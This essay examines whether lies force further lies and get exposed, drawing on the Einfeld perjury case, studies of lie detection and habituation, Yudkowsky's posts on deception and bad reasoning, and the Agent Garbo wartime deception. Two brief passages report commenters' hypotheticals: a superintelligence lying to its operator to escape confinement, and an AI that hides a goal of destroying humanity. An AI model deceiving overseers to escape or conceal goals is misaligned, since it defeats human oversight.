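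In August 2006 Einfeld swore in court that he had lent the car to a friend, the American professor Teresa Brennan, and the magistrate dismissed the case. He could hardly have left the driver unnamed, because anyone who says that somebody else was driving will be asked who. But Brennan had died three years before the camera photographed the car. Prosecutors later alleged that he knew this, as The Independent's *High-profile Australian barrister 'lied to avoid speeding tickets'* reported from the committal hearing. If they were right, he may have chosen her because she could not contradict him. Quintilian had recommended that advocates use the words of the dead for the same reason, but Brennan's date of death was published, so Einfeld's claim could be checked.

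The lie might have gone unnoticed if a different editor had been on duty. *The Speeding Ticket That Sent a Judge to Jail*, an issue of Now I Know, a newsletter on historical curiosities, describes how a fairly new reporter at Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* wrote a short report of the hearing. The piece reached the associate editor, Michael Beach, who knew Brennan's work and knew that she was dead, so he told the reporter to call Einfeld.

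Einfeld needed another lie because she was dead. Admitting the truth now meant admitting perjury, and saying nothing would have left in place his claim that a dead woman had been driving. Now I Know adds that he first tried to stop the newspaper from publishing. When that failed, he said he had meant a different Teresa Brennan, who had also lived in the United States and died after going back there, so nobody could interview her either.

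The police opened an investigation, and Einfeld gave them a 20-page statement about the second Brennan and his dealings with her. Practice Source's *Former Australian Federal Court judge could face jail* reports that his later guilty plea dated this false statement to about 23 August 2006, roughly two weeks after the hearing. He had to make the statement because the second Brennan had left no traces. A real friend with a car would have had an address, a flight and some reason for visiting, and the police were bound to ask about them.

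If a friend had his Lexus that day, Einfeld presumably needed another way to get around. He said he had been using his mother's Toyota Corolla. He evidently hadn't thought of the security footage, which showed that the Corolla had stayed in the garage of her apartment block, according to The Independent's *Sydney rights lawyer jailed for perjury*.

Other people could also have contradicted him about the car. According to the prosecution, he had lunch that day with a former television journalist, Vivian Schenker, and then collected four people, including his mother, from a theatre. Schenker at first backed his claim about the Corolla. After a warning that lying to the police could lead to charges, she changed her story and agreed to testify for the prosecution, The Independent reported. His lie depended on her continuing to lie as well, and the risk of prosecution made her unwilling to do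 so.

Angela Liati, who reportedly had never met Einfeld, supported his account by falsely telling police that she had been using the Lexus on the day of the offence. The Jewish Chronicle's *The lawyer, the lies and the fast ladies* describes her story of having met Brennan at a meditation retreat as obviously untrue. A jury convicted her. Nothing forced her to lie, and it's not clear that the branching model should count her lie, but the lie gave police another false account to investigate.

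Einfeld pleaded guilty in October 2008 to perjury and to perverting the course of justice. Prosecutors had originally brought 14 charges, so much of what they alleged did not lead to a conviction. In March 2009 Justice James sentenced him to three years in prison, with a minimum of two. LEAP's *Einfeld v Regina*, an automatically generated summary of his failed appeal, divides the sentence into partly overlapping terms of 21 months for the false testimony in court and 27 months for the false statement to the police. If the summary is accurate, he received a longer term for the statement meant to protect his false testimony than for the testimony itself.

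The lie about a second Brennan came closest to being forced, because by then Einfeld could not answer honestly without confessing to a crime. It is less clear that he had to give the police a 20-page statement. As a former judge, he would have known that a suspect can decline to make one, but declining would have looked terrible for a man with his reputation. James thinks Einfeld might conceivably have got out with some sympathy if he had stopped lying when the newspaper found out about Brennan. That seems optimistic, since he had already lied under oath, but stopping would at least have spared him the longer of his two prison sentences.

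James also suggests, not very seriously, that Einfeld could have said he lent the car to a secret agent whose name he couldn't reveal. Like the confidential negotiation in Yudkowsky's dialogue, this excuse is meant to make refusing to answer look respectable. A magistrate might not have believed it, but newspaper editors would have had no name to recognise.

### What a famous case leaves out

Yudkowsky writes in *Of Lies and Black Swan Blowups* that the theory about entangled traces and sudden collapse has "a certain number of exemplars in real life", but adds that "obvious selective reporting is at work in our hearing about this one." Newspapers don't cover drivers who blame a friend and hear no more about it. Einfeld's case shows that a trivial lie can grow into a catastrophe, but not how often this happens.

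Einfeld's own record suggests that lies which need no further lies usually go unreported. When the New South Wales Court of Appeal struck him off the roll of lawyers in 2009, it found that he had also sworn false declarations in 1999, 2003 and 2004, each time naming someone else as the driver of his car to escape a traffic penalty. As far as the public record shows, these earlier lies worked without any supporting story like the second Brennan or the borrowed Corolla. They came to light only after the 2006 lie led people to look into his past. *Einfeld airs his regrets on TV program* (The Australian, 2009) reported that he told a television interviewer he was not "the slightest bit dishonest" and had just made a mistake, but the court described a pattern lasting some seven years.

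This pattern is better evidence that lying is a black-swan bet than that lies spread. The same kind of lie brought Einfeld a small gain several times, and then the next one destroyed his career. The pattern also fits poorly with another part of the theory Yudkowsky was illustrating, that honest people are bad at lying. Although James calls Einfeld "anything but a natural liar", and the later lies were certainly clumsy, he had practice at lying.

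The setting mattered too. Jonathan Aitken, a former British cabinet minister, went to prison for perjury in 1999 over a sworn story that also grew more complicated as people questioned it. In court, it is somebody's job to ask questions, and refusing to answer is damaging. A lie told there will probably have a much higher R than the same lie told at dinner.

### Making liars improvise

Experimenters can avoid selective reporting by deciding in advance who will lie. Since the 2000s, psychologists have also tried to base an interview technique on the claim that one lie requires more. They ask questions that require a liar to invent something new, then check the answers.

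In *Outsmarting the Liars*, an experiment published in 2009, Aldert Vrij and colleagues studied pairs of volunteers. Some pairs had lunch together in a restaurant, while others only had to pretend they had. All of them could prepare before the researchers interviewed each person separately. The interviewer began with predictable questions, such as what the two had done in the restaurant, and the answers within lying pairs matched about as well as those within truthful pairs. The interviewer then asked about space and time, for instance where the pair had sat in relation to the front door or who had finished eating first, and also asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant.

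Here the liars' answers agreed much less. Two people who had been at the table could both remember it, but two liars each had to make one up without knowing what the other would invent. By comparing the answers within each pair, especially the drawings, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80 percent of liars and truth-tellers with the most successful measure, compared with about half by guessing.

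Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested a different technique in 2006, the strategic use of evidence. In their experiment, 82 police trainees each interviewed one of 82 mock suspects. The guilty suspects had taken a wallet from a briefcase, and the innocent ones had handled the briefcase for a harmless reason, so the interviewers had incriminating evidence against both. Half of the trainees had learned to let the suspect give a free account and to ask questions that touched on the evidence without revealing it. An innocent suspect has little reason to leave out the briefcase, but a guilty one who doesn't know about the fingerprints is tempted to deny having been near it.

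Of the 41 trained interviewers, 35 (85.4 percent) judged their suspect correctly, compared with 23 of the 41 untrained ones (56.1 percent). The gap arose largely because liars who faced a trained interviewer contradicted the evidence more. This is good support for the causal version of the argument. A guilty suspect gave himself away because he didn't know about the fingerprints. If he had known, he could have invented an innocent reason for touching the briefcase.

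Later reviews support both techniques to some extent. In 2014 Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and Timothy Luke pooled studies of the strategic use of evidence. They found that liars' statements conflicted with the evidence more than truth-tellers' did, and that the difference was larger when interviewers used the technique. In 2017 Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank combined studies of three related methods, including unexpected questions. Accuracy was 71 percent with these methods and 56 percent with standard interviews. Timothy Levine and colleagues re-examined the same studies a year later and argued that weak comparison groups and unreliable data had produced much of the apparent gain. The 80 and 85 percent from the early experiments are therefore probably closer to a best case than a typical result.

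These experiments also create the conditions that force supporting lies. The interviewer always asks a question to which the truth would be damaging, and a volunteer who has agreed to take part can't easily walk out. Under these conditions, liars have to invent further details, which often create contradictions. But in daily life few people ask a friend to sketch the restaurant, so the experiments provide little evidence about the average lie. They are more relevant to someone who expects to be questioned by a person who already has evidence, which was Einfeld's position once the police became involved.

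### When the truth needs explaining too

If lies are risky because they lead to more questions, it matters whether the truth does too. The commenter who imagined a boss making an honest employee look like a liar thought the truth can also lead to more questions, particularly when a powerful person has prepared the false story in advance.

The Einfeld case shows how this could happen. Suppose another driver really had lent his car to a visiting friend called Teresa Brennan, who shared her name with a dead professor and had since died herself. His true story would have sounded the same as Einfeld's false one. He would have faced the same call from the newspaper and the same police questions, and he might have misremembered some details. Schenker agreed under cross-examination that her memory of the day was imperfect. An honest witness can contradict herself too, which is one reason inconsistencies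 are a fallible way to identify liars.

The honest driver still has an advantage. His friend would have gone through passport control, slept somewhere and perhaps used a bank card, and any records of this would support his account even if he didn't know about them. In Einfeld's case, every record the police looked for made his position worse. An honest person may have to give as many explanations as a liar, but a competent investigation will tend to make his more believable.

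This advantage helps little when nobody investigates, or when the liar controls the records and the witnesses. An employee may be telling the truth and still lose if her boss has already spoken to everyone. The objection is right about such cases, and they are not rare. Honesty can bring trouble too, so anyone choosing between honesty and a lie should compare the trouble each will bring.

The objection also shows that R depends on the liar as well as on the lie, which is easy to miss in the branching model. A boss's subordinates may be afraid to ask him awkward questions, and if one does ask, he can refuse to answer with little risk to himself. A false story that would force a junior employee to tell a dozen supporting lies might require none from the boss. Einfeld had some of this protection until he had to answer to a newspaper and the police.

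## Lying about the rules of evidence, and the effect on the liar

Einfeld's lies were all about particular things: a driver, a friend, a Toyota. *Dark Side Epistemology*, which Yudkowsky published two days after *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, makes the stronger claim that someone who lies to well-informed people will also have to misstate the general laws that connect facts, and then the rules of reasoning. Epistemology is the study of how people know things, and the "dark side", a phrase from *Star Wars*, is Yudkowsky's name for bad rules of reasoning that people invent to protect false beliefs.

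### From facts to laws to rules of reasoning

His main example is creationism, the belief that a designer made living things more or less as they are. To a creationist, he writes, choosing "intelligent design" over "natural selection" can feel like choosing a sports team. A biologist knows how much else would have to change. To argue for design one fact at a time, a creationist would have to misdescribe almost every part of the body, and Yudkowsky lists the retina, the layout of the brain and the weak forces that hold proteins together. He doesn't say what is wrong with the retina, but biologists often point out that its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, so each eye has a blind spot. (He overstates the point about proteins a little. Strong covalent bonds hold the chain of a protein together, and the weak forces mostly keep it folded.)

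According to Yudkowsky, most creationists take a shortcut instead and misstate the theory of evolution itself. They change the claimed causal links between facts and leave the facts themselves alone. Someone who claims that natural selection could never produce an eye, for example, doesn't need to discuss the eye's blind spot.

A biologist will reply that the theory has survived a century and a half of testing. To get around this, the creationist has to stop talking about living things and say something false about science, for instance that evolution is "only a theory", as if scientists used the word to mean a guess. Or he points out that scientists admit they aren't absolutely certain, as if that left the question wide open.

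Each kind of lie interferes with a different part of the calculation a listener should make. Suppose she knows of ten independent observations, each ten times more likely if a claim is false than if it is true. Together they should multiply her odds against the claim by ten billion. A liar can deny all ten observations, which takes ten lies. He can instead tell one lie about the law behind them, so that she thinks each observation is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and her odds don't change. Or he can convince her that evidence has no bearing on questions of this kind, so that she doesn't use the ratios at all.

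The more general lie saves effort but conflicts with more facts. Someone who denies natural selection has to explain why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, which has nothing to do with the human eye. A false rule of reasoning also conflicts with the liar's own habits, since hardly anyone who says that beliefs need no evidence would buy a used car without evidence that it runs. But listeners may not notice that the rule is false, because few people know the rules of reasoning well enough to state them.

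When LessWrong reran the post in 2012, the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Dark Side Epistemology* presented facts, laws and rules as alternatives, any one of which is enough for a convincing lie. Yudkowsky describes a progression in which each falsehood covers for the one before. His example partly fits both descriptions. Creationists deny the theory of evolution instead of lying about the retina, but they misuse the word "theory" to cover up what they have said about evolution. The difference matters for the claim that lies spread, because a liar who finds a sufficiently general falsehood may need fewer supporting lies than one who lies about particulars.

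Most creationists also aren't lying, because they believe what they say. Yudkowsky grants something similar near the end of the post, that most people who pass on bad advice about thinking are "more duped than duplicitous". So the example shows how people defend a false claim against informed critics, whether or not they believe it.

### The dragon in the garage

Yudkowsky thinks the same thing happens when people deceive themselves. His example is a man who believes he has a dragon in his garage, an idea familiar from the astronomer Carl Sagan. When a visitor proposes tests, Sagan's owner makes up facts to explain each one away, saying that the dragon is invisible, that it floats and so leaves no footprints, and that its fire gives off no heat. Yudkowsky's owner disputes the rules of evidence instead.

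The visitor asks for evidence, and the owner asks why he should need any. The visitor says that beliefs in general require evidence, and the owner replies that beliefs about dragons are an exception. The visitor then explains that the rule exists because you can't draw an accurate map of a city without walking its streets and putting down what you see, and lines drawn at random in a living room will almost certainly be wrong. The owner points to the word "almost" and says he may go on believing as long as there is still a chance.

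In a variant, the owner has always agreed in public that beliefs require evidence, but he never thought to apply this to his dragon. He thinks fast and says that the dragon belongs to a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own authority. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had used the word "magisterium" in arguing that science and religion answer different questions.

The owner began with a false belief about a garage and now has one about probability, which he could apply to anything. Yudkowsky worries about false beliefs that people think they ought to protect. He doesn't think a false belief does lasting damage if the person drops it on discovering the mistake. But someone protecting a belief can't understand why evidence matters without threatening that belief, and Yudkowsky says that a single protected belief can keep someone from ever becoming an advanced reasoner. Because of this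 danger, he wanted a near-absolute rule against self-deception.

The dialogue is the only support he gives for this, and one comment suggests that he exaggerates. The commenter thought that almost everyone outside "hardcore rationality" kept such double standards, including people who look up refutations of creationist arguments but accept what the biologist Richard Dawkins says on his authority. If nearly everybody exempts some beliefs from scrutiny, and many of them reason well about other things, the exemption can't usually do severe damage to their reasoning.

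A commenter on the 2012 rerun objected that nobody can lie to himself. If the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, either he knows the truth and the deception has failed, or he doesn't know it and was never lying. This seems right on a strict definition of lying. But for Yudkowsky's account, it is enough that the owner begins to suspect he needs evidence and then pushes the thought away. He doesn't have to believe two contradictory things at once.

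Another commenter noticed that this creates a different problem, since people who are good enough at suppressing contradictions don't need false rules of reasoning. The man who claims to own a dragon, for example, could change the subject instead of inventing a philosophy to defend his claim. Building false rules is even risky, because a larger system of excuses will conflict with experience more often.

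### Where the spread stops

A lie spreads from facts to rules of evidence only if the challengers know enough to see the conflict and care enough to keep asking, and the liar refuses to give up the claim. The dragon's owner keeps defending the claim because the visitor keeps questioning it. If the visitor had dropped the subject, the owner would not have needed to say anything about evidence. A visitor who had never thought about maps or probability might have accepted the exception for dragons. The owner could also have admitted that there was no dragon.

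A stubborn liar might not lie about the rules of evidence even under persistent questioning. Einfeld held on to his story for about two years while newspapers, police and prosecutors disproved it. He invented more facts but, as far as the reports show, never argued that a death record or security footage doesn't count as evidence. Schön, the physicist with the duplicated graphs, made excuses about mixed-up and deleted files. Neither man had anything to gain from disputing the rules of evidence, because courts and physicists don't let the accused choose them.

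A creationist can gain from lying about what the word "theory" means, because he is often trying to convince a school board or a congregation rather than the biologist. Those listeners may not know which of the two is right. The argument therefore also depends on somebody the liar wants to convince being willing to accept the false rule, a condition Yudkowsky doesn't state.

### Bad rules and bad motives

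Yudkowsky suspects that many familiar sayings about how to think began as defences of a lie. He implies that nobody would come up with "Everyone has a right to their own opinion" to protect a truth, but he gives no history of the saying. One commenter was fairly confident that it came from people protecting themselves against others who were hiding from the truth. That seems at least as plausible, given how often authorities have punished people for correct opinions.

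He also asked readers to list other bad rules of this kind, rather than mere false beliefs. Some replies fit, such as "That may be true for you, but not for me" and the habit of saying "I feel that" before a factual claim so that nobody can dispute it. But one reader listed animal rights, alternative energy and the whole American political vocabulary, and another objected that several of these were specific assertions, not rules of reasoning. A much later commenter, describing arguments with people who deny climate science, wondered whether such people might literally lack self-awareness. Somebody replied that this could be the time to ask whether one's own thinking had gone wrong.

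Yudkowsky had warned against this in the post. He says he doesn't want to give readers a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that could be used to dismiss any position. He says they should refute a bad rule on its merits, "not by accusing its inventor of bad intentions". This advice follows from his own account, because a person who rejects every unwelcome argument as the work of liars has adopted a rule that protects his beliefs from evidence.

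If a salesman would praise a car whether or not it was any good, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the buyer should think no better or worse of the car than she did before he spoke. His honesty matters much less if he offers something she can check herself, such as a service record.

### Deceivers who know what they are doing

A commenter called Roland agreed with Yudkowsky about self-deception but not about people who deceive others on purpose. Some of them are very clever, Roland wrote, and know exactly which biases they are exploiting, as books on marketing show. He argued that if lying ruined the liar's reasoning, a superintelligence that lied to its human operator to escape confinement would become stupid. Yudkowsky answered, "Roland, these are the Sith masters." In *Star Wars* the Sith serve the dark side knowingly, so he seems to have accepted that such people exist.

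If so, he conceded a good deal. A deliberate deceiver keeps one account for himself and another for his audience. The false rules appear only in the audience's account, and the deceiver needs sound reasoning to predict what they will believe. The damage then falls on whoever believes the lie and starts to defend it. Yudkowsky says that you shouldn't give anyone a belief to protect unless you would also give them a frontal lobotomy. That is a moral reason to spare the victims, and a selfish marketer could agree with it and keep lying.

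Roland's objection would be weaker if liars gradually came to believe their own lies, and psychologists have tested whether they do. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a review, describes experiments in which people first rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them before the age of ten. About two weeks later they had to tell an experimenter, falsely, that one of the unlikely events had happened. A week after that they rated the same events again, honestly. On average they believed in the event less than before the lie, perhaps because inventing the details had reminded them that the story was made up. But in two of the studies between 10 and 16 percent of participants believed in it more.

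*The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth* reports an average change in belief of 1.27 points on an 8-point scale for lies people had told. It suggests that belief in the truth might erode slowly, and continue to erode if the liar keeps up the story and other people reinforce it. One proposed cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards, which a liar can reduce by becoming less sure that he lied. The idea is plausible for someone who tells the same story for years, but experiments lasting a few weeks can't establish it.

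The evidence that lying affects memory is more consistent. In the experiments that *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory* reviews, people watched a video or looked at pictures and then answered questions, some of them by denying details they had seen. When they later had to be honest, those who had denied a detail were less likely to remember whether they had discussed it with the interviewer. A few studies found that denial also weakened memory of the event itself, particularly when the lie took a lot of effort or emotion. According to *The effect of lying on memory in daily life*, pretending to have forgotten something can also weaken memory of it. Quintilian's proverb is that a liar needs a good memory, but false denials seem to damage his memory of what he has and hasn't talked about.

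These experiments tested beliefs about particular events and memories of particular conversations. *Dark Side Epistemology* claims that liars become worse at judging evidence in general, which the experiments didn't test. For now, Roland's objection holds for most deliberate liars, though a minority may gradually come to believe what they say.

### When lying gets easier

Lying might also change the liar, whatever the lie is about. The man who invented a business trip has to lie about his absent boss to keep up the first lie. If he pads his expenses a month later because lying no longer bothers him much, the first lie didn't require it, and he might have done it even if nobody had ever asked about the trip. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a reaction with repetition.

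Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) tested for this adaptation in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*. Their 55 participants saw photographs of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies, each for three seconds, and advised a partner how much money was inside. The partner was really an assistant of the researchers. In some blocks of 60 pictures, the participant secretly earned more if the partner overestimated. In a baseline block, both gained from accuracy, which gave the researchers an honest estimate for each jar to compare with the estimates from the other blocks.

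Participants overstated the amount by £7.11 on average when this benefited them at their partner's expense, and by £12.84 when it benefited both. They hardly exaggerated when it would have cost them money and helped only the partner. The exaggerations that benefited the participant grew over a block. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped only the participant grew, while lies that helped only the partner stayed steady. Lying for someone else's sake may therefore not escalate, but a lie for a good cause that also pays the liar's salary would belong with the lies that benefited both, which grew.

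Since each jar was a separate question and nobody challenged the answers, participants never had to tell one lie to support another. Garrett and colleagues also gave no feedback and based payment on only one randomly chosen picture, so participants couldn't have learned from experience that lying earned them more.

The researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants during the task. A region centred on the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded less to the same amount of self-serving dishonesty as the block went on. Bigger drops in this response from one picture to the next tended to come before bigger increases in lying. The researchers speculate that people were getting used to an unpleasant feeling, but acknowledge that brain activity is an uncertain guide to emotion. The correlations between dishonesty and picture number were high (0.66 and 0.83), but they come from averages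 over all participants, which hide most of the variation between people.

In 2021 a journal retracted a 2012 paper on dishonesty because it contained fabricated data. Dan Ariely, who co-wrote both that paper and the jar study, denies fabricating the data. Neil Garrett collected the jar study's data and analysed them with Tali Sharot.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, in *The slippery slope* (2015), studied temptations that grow. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers check later who had taken too much. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per answer in the third.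 For the last group, the pay rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50, and these students cheated at twice the rate of the others. The researchers argue that small offences are easy to justify and make the next, slightly larger one easier to justify too. With only about 24 students in each group, the factor of two is a rough estimate.

Other experiments have found the opposite. In a bidding game that Nils Köbis and colleagues designed, players could bribe an official in two steps, first with a banquet and then with a holiday, or all at once for the same total cost. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that players were much more likely to bribe when they could do it all at once. Daniel Effron and colleagues found that over 20 rounds, people didn't lie more until the last round, which they knew was their final chance.

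Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, suspected that the method of payment explained the disagreement, because Garrett and colleagues had paid for one random trial and Effron and colleagues for every round. They had 76 students roll a die on a computer over 20 rounds and write down the first throw of each, after falsely telling them that the program couldn't store it. Lying increased over the session when the researchers promised to pay for one random round, but rose and then fell when they promised to pay for every round. They drew their curves through zero at a round nobody played, which exaggerates the early rise, but a separate analysis also found that the two groups changed differently over time.

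Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had already tested the same explanation without success. Their participants rolled real dice in private while remembering strings of letters. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, where the researchers promised to pay for every roll, the average report went from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, so lying if anything declined. In the second experiment, lying didn't increase significantly even though they promised to pay for only one random roll. They note that they measured dishonesty differently from Garrett and colleagues and added a memory task, so this isn't strictly a failed replication. But the effect disappeared when the task changed from jars to dice, so it isn't a dependable law of human nature.

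*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reported six experiments in which repeated offences could turn into continuous dishonesty. Gradual change made this more likely, as Welsh and colleagues would expect, and drawing people's attention to their self-interest made it less likely. Habituation probably happens to some people under some conditions, but nobody has followed it from small lies in a laboratory to large ones years later.

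Einfeld's repeated false declarations look like a real example, but he may just have learned that blaming another driver worked. Either way, the earlier declarations may have helped lead him to make the one that sent him to prison, even if they didn't require it.

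## Lies that stay contained

Before the speeding ticket that ruined him, Einfeld had three times blamed somebody else for a traffic offence and got away with it. As far as anyone knows, those were contained lies, meaning lies that stay believed with few or no supporting lies. The modest version of the entanglement argument allows for such exceptions, but someone deciding whether to tell a particular lie needs to know which lies will stay contained. Different contained lies also count against different parts of the argument.

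### Lies about one's own mind

A commenter under *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* called lies about one's own past motives flawless, "at least for the moment". The commenter thought they worked best when the lie sounds more plausible than the truth.

Suppose a woman resigns because she can't stand her manager, but says she wants more time with her children. The trace claim is false, or nearly false, of this lie. Either motive would lead her to hand in the same letter on the same day, so the letter doesn't favor one over the other (its likelihood ratio is 1). Yudkowsky's pebble example depends on the listener knowing more about pebbles than the liar does, but this woman knows more than her listeners about why she resigned. Few facts conflict with her story, and she can foresee most of them because she knows which friends heard her complain and what she wrote to them.

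She isn't a perfect authority on herself, and her husband may understand her motives better than she does. Motives and feelings also affect what people do next. If she takes an equally demanding job a month later, her story will look doubtful. A guest who falsely says he loved the fish soup may get it on every visit, and each time he has to lie again or explain himself. Lies about feelings are therefore safest when they concern something that is over.

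Another commenter imagined an artificial intelligence that changes its own goals, arrives at one that involves destroying all human life, and denies it. The commenter saw no way for the Great Web of Causality to expose this lie before the machine began to act on the goal, unless people had a lie detector or access to the source code.

It isn't clear that polite formulas such as "I'm fine" are lies, though they may seem to be the most common contained ones. Immanuel Kant, who was stricter about lying than almost any other philosopher, asked whether it is a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant", and remarked that this deceives nobody. Suppose that 98 percent of people who feel well say they are fine, and so do 90 percent of those who feel terrible. A colleague who thought the speaker 80 percent likely to be well should raise that estimate to only about 81 percent on hearing the answer.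 The answer creates hardly any false belief, so the speaker doesn't need a second lie to protect it.

Someone could answer that a miserable person who says "I'm fine" does want the colleague to believe it, and that the extra percentage point is a small deception. Whether it is probably depends on the conversation. If a close friend asks because she is worried, the same words are a real lie about feelings, and she is much more likely to ask again. Greetings in a corridor shouldn't count as evidence against the claim that lies spread.

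### Small changes to a true story

Sam Harris warned that liars must keep protecting their lies from facts that contradict them. In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong called this a myth that appeals to people who love truth. The commenter's method was to tell "elegant lies", which differ from the truth only in minor ways that are hard to verify. The liar then has to remember the few details he changed and otherwise behave as an honest person would if those details were true.

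The man who invented a whole business trip was clumsy by this standard. Suppose instead that he really went on one, and his meeting ended at four, but he tells his wife it ended at seven. His hotel bill, train ticket and boss's memory all confirm the trip. Perhaps only two traces conflict with his story: the memory of a colleague who left with him and a receipt from a bar. If each trace independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing him, two traces give a 4 percent chance, compared with 33 percent for a story with 20 traces.

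One reply proposed treating lying as a problem in computational complexity, by asking how much computing it takes to construct a falsehood that others can't easily distinguish from the truth. Someone else mentioned a guessing game in which one player thinks of a whole number from one to a million and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. If the answers are honest, 20 questions are always enough, because each can halve the remaining range. If the first player may lie once, the second can ask each question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree, which takes at most 41 questions. The questioner can always find the number as long as there is a fixed limit on the number of lies.

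Without the limit, a player thinking of 700 could answer every question as if the number were 701. He would never contradict himself, so no amount of questioning would expose him. An elegant liar does much the same in conversation. To catch the player, the questioner needs outside information, such as a piece of paper on which he wrote the number.

Choosing which details to change is the hard part. Another reply to the 2011 comment pointed out that efficient lies are hard to construct, especially in mid-conversation, although practice and the listener's trust help a lot. When Einfeld claimed that he had been using his mother's Corolla, he changed one detail of his day, but a security camera had recorded that detail.

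The commenter may have overestimated elegant lies in thinking they could achieve almost anything the truth could. When a small detail is worth lying about, something usually depends on it, and whoever stands to lose has a reason to check. A false date on a contract may be off by only one digit, but the other side's lawyer will look at it. Elegant lies are good counterexamples to the spread claim, because a liar who chooses the detail well may never need another lie, but they are weaker counterexamples to the exposure claim.

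The same commenter described the cruder method of letting people catch you, then getting angry and bullying them into accepting that you didn't lie. It works on listeners who aren't quite certain and dislike conflict. They may no longer believe the lie, so it isn't contained in the sense used here, but the liar suffers no consequences for being caught. This counts against the part of the exposure claim that concerns consequences.

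### Bored listeners and dangerous ones

Some lies conflict with many facts but survive because nobody cares. A man who falsely tells his dentist that he flosses every day is lying to someone who can see that he doesn't, but usually nothing happens. The trace claim is true of his lie, but he has little to fear from spread or exposure. One commenter under *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* thought that an unscrupulous person might be content to fool some people some of the time, and would worry about exposure only if he valued a spotless reputation more than a quick gain.

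The lie to an enemy at the door is the most famous example of a justified lie, but it is one of the least contained. When the grandmother in the comments told a Gestapo officer that nobody was in the house, the people she was hiding were a short walk away. The officer had a strong reason to search and the power to do so, and she could not politely decline to answer. So her case is not evidence against the trace claim or the exposure claim.

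This case is evidence against the rule claim. If the truth would certainly lead the officer to the people in hiding, and silence almost certainly would, a lie that fails half the time still gives them a much better chance. The woman who lied also needed the officer to believe her only until he left. These odds don't settle whether she was morally entitled to lie.

The same commenter also told a story about being a teenager in France during the Rwandan genocide. For a few weeks, the commenter's family hid a Hutu man in their home. His relatives had been helping Tutsi escape, and the killers had murdered all of them and threatened him too. The French authorities considered only Tutsi in danger, so they could legally have deported him. The commenter made excuses not to invite friends home, because the secret could have spread quickly among teenagers.

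This deception needed more than one lie, because each friend who hoped for an invitation had to hear some excuse. But a friend who hears that the house is a mess is unlikely to investigate, so the excuses probably led to few further lies. The short time also lowered the risk of discovery. Assuming, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of discovery each week, the risk was about 8 percent over four weeks and would have been about 65 percent over a year.

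### Agent Garbo

A much larger deception lasted for years and needed hundreds of supporting lies, so it was not contained. It matters here because the people it deceived didn't find out in time for knowing to help them.

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, caught German spies and made many of them send false reports home. The Oxford historian J. C. Masterman chaired the Twenty Committee, which supervised these agents. In *The double-cross system in the war of 1939 to 1945*, he claimed that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

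The most successful agent, codenamed Garbo, was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism and had never really worked for the Germans. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, a history on the service's website, the British turned him away all three times he approached them in 1941. He then convinced German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi with official business in London. The Germans taught him secret writing and told him to recruit agents in Britain. Pujol went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports as if from London, using a guidebook to England, a book about the Royal Navy and some magazines from the library.

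He had never been to Britain, so he was in the same position as Yudkowsky's man with the pebble. In one report he wrote that there were men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine", though Glaswegians didn't drink much wine or measure it in litres. He also couldn't add up his expenses in British money, which had twelve pence to the shilling and twenty shillings to the pound, so he listed them separately and promised to send the total later. The remark about wine was the kind of trace that the trace claim predicts, because he didn't know he was leaving it. It did him no harm because the Germans who read his letters knew as little about Glasgow as he did.

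In *Imaginary convoy*, Pujol recalls claiming in his first message from Portugal that he had already found three helpers, in Glasgow, Liverpool and the west of England. In April 1942 the British brought him to London, where he worked with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 the two had invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, including a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. From August 1943 they sent most of their reports by radio, so they had to invent a radio mechanic as well.

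Pujol's fictional agent in Liverpool shows how one lie could force others. A large fleet was about to sail from the port, and a spy living there would have seen it. Reporting it would betray a real operation, but the Germans were bound to hear of the fleet eventually and would wonder why he had said nothing. So Pujol told them the man had fallen ill just before it sailed. Later the agent "died", and MI5 put a notice of his death in the local newspaper. The Germans then agreed to pay his widow a pension, so Pujol had to invent a widow, who also joined the network.

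Other inventions had similar causes. The Germans wanted information about the Isle of Wight, which a spy could hardly have entered, so Pujol and Harris invented a Venezuelan agent, claimed he had gone there, and made up an adventure to explain how he got in. The Germans liked the story and thought more highly of him afterwards.

Pujol invented some of his 27 sub-agents for other reasons. The Germans had asked for a network, he found it convenient to have people to blame for his mistakes, and MI5 wanted to overwhelm the enemy with reports. Garbo is still good evidence for the claim that lies spread, because once he said he had a man in Liverpool, he had to account for what the man saw there.

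An ordinary liar has to guess whether people believe him, but MI5 could find out whether the Germans believed its double agent Garbo. German officers in Madrid sent his reports on to Berlin in cipher, and British codebreakers were reading the messages. In 1943 Garbo described a huge, fictitious underground arms depot in the Chislehurst caves in Kent. He proposed to blow it up and invited one of his German handlers to come and help plan the attack. The decrypted messages showed that the officers in Madrid had told Berlin about the depot but not about the sabotage or the invitation. MI5 could therefore see that the Germans believed the depot existed and that the officers did not want to risk themselves or their network.

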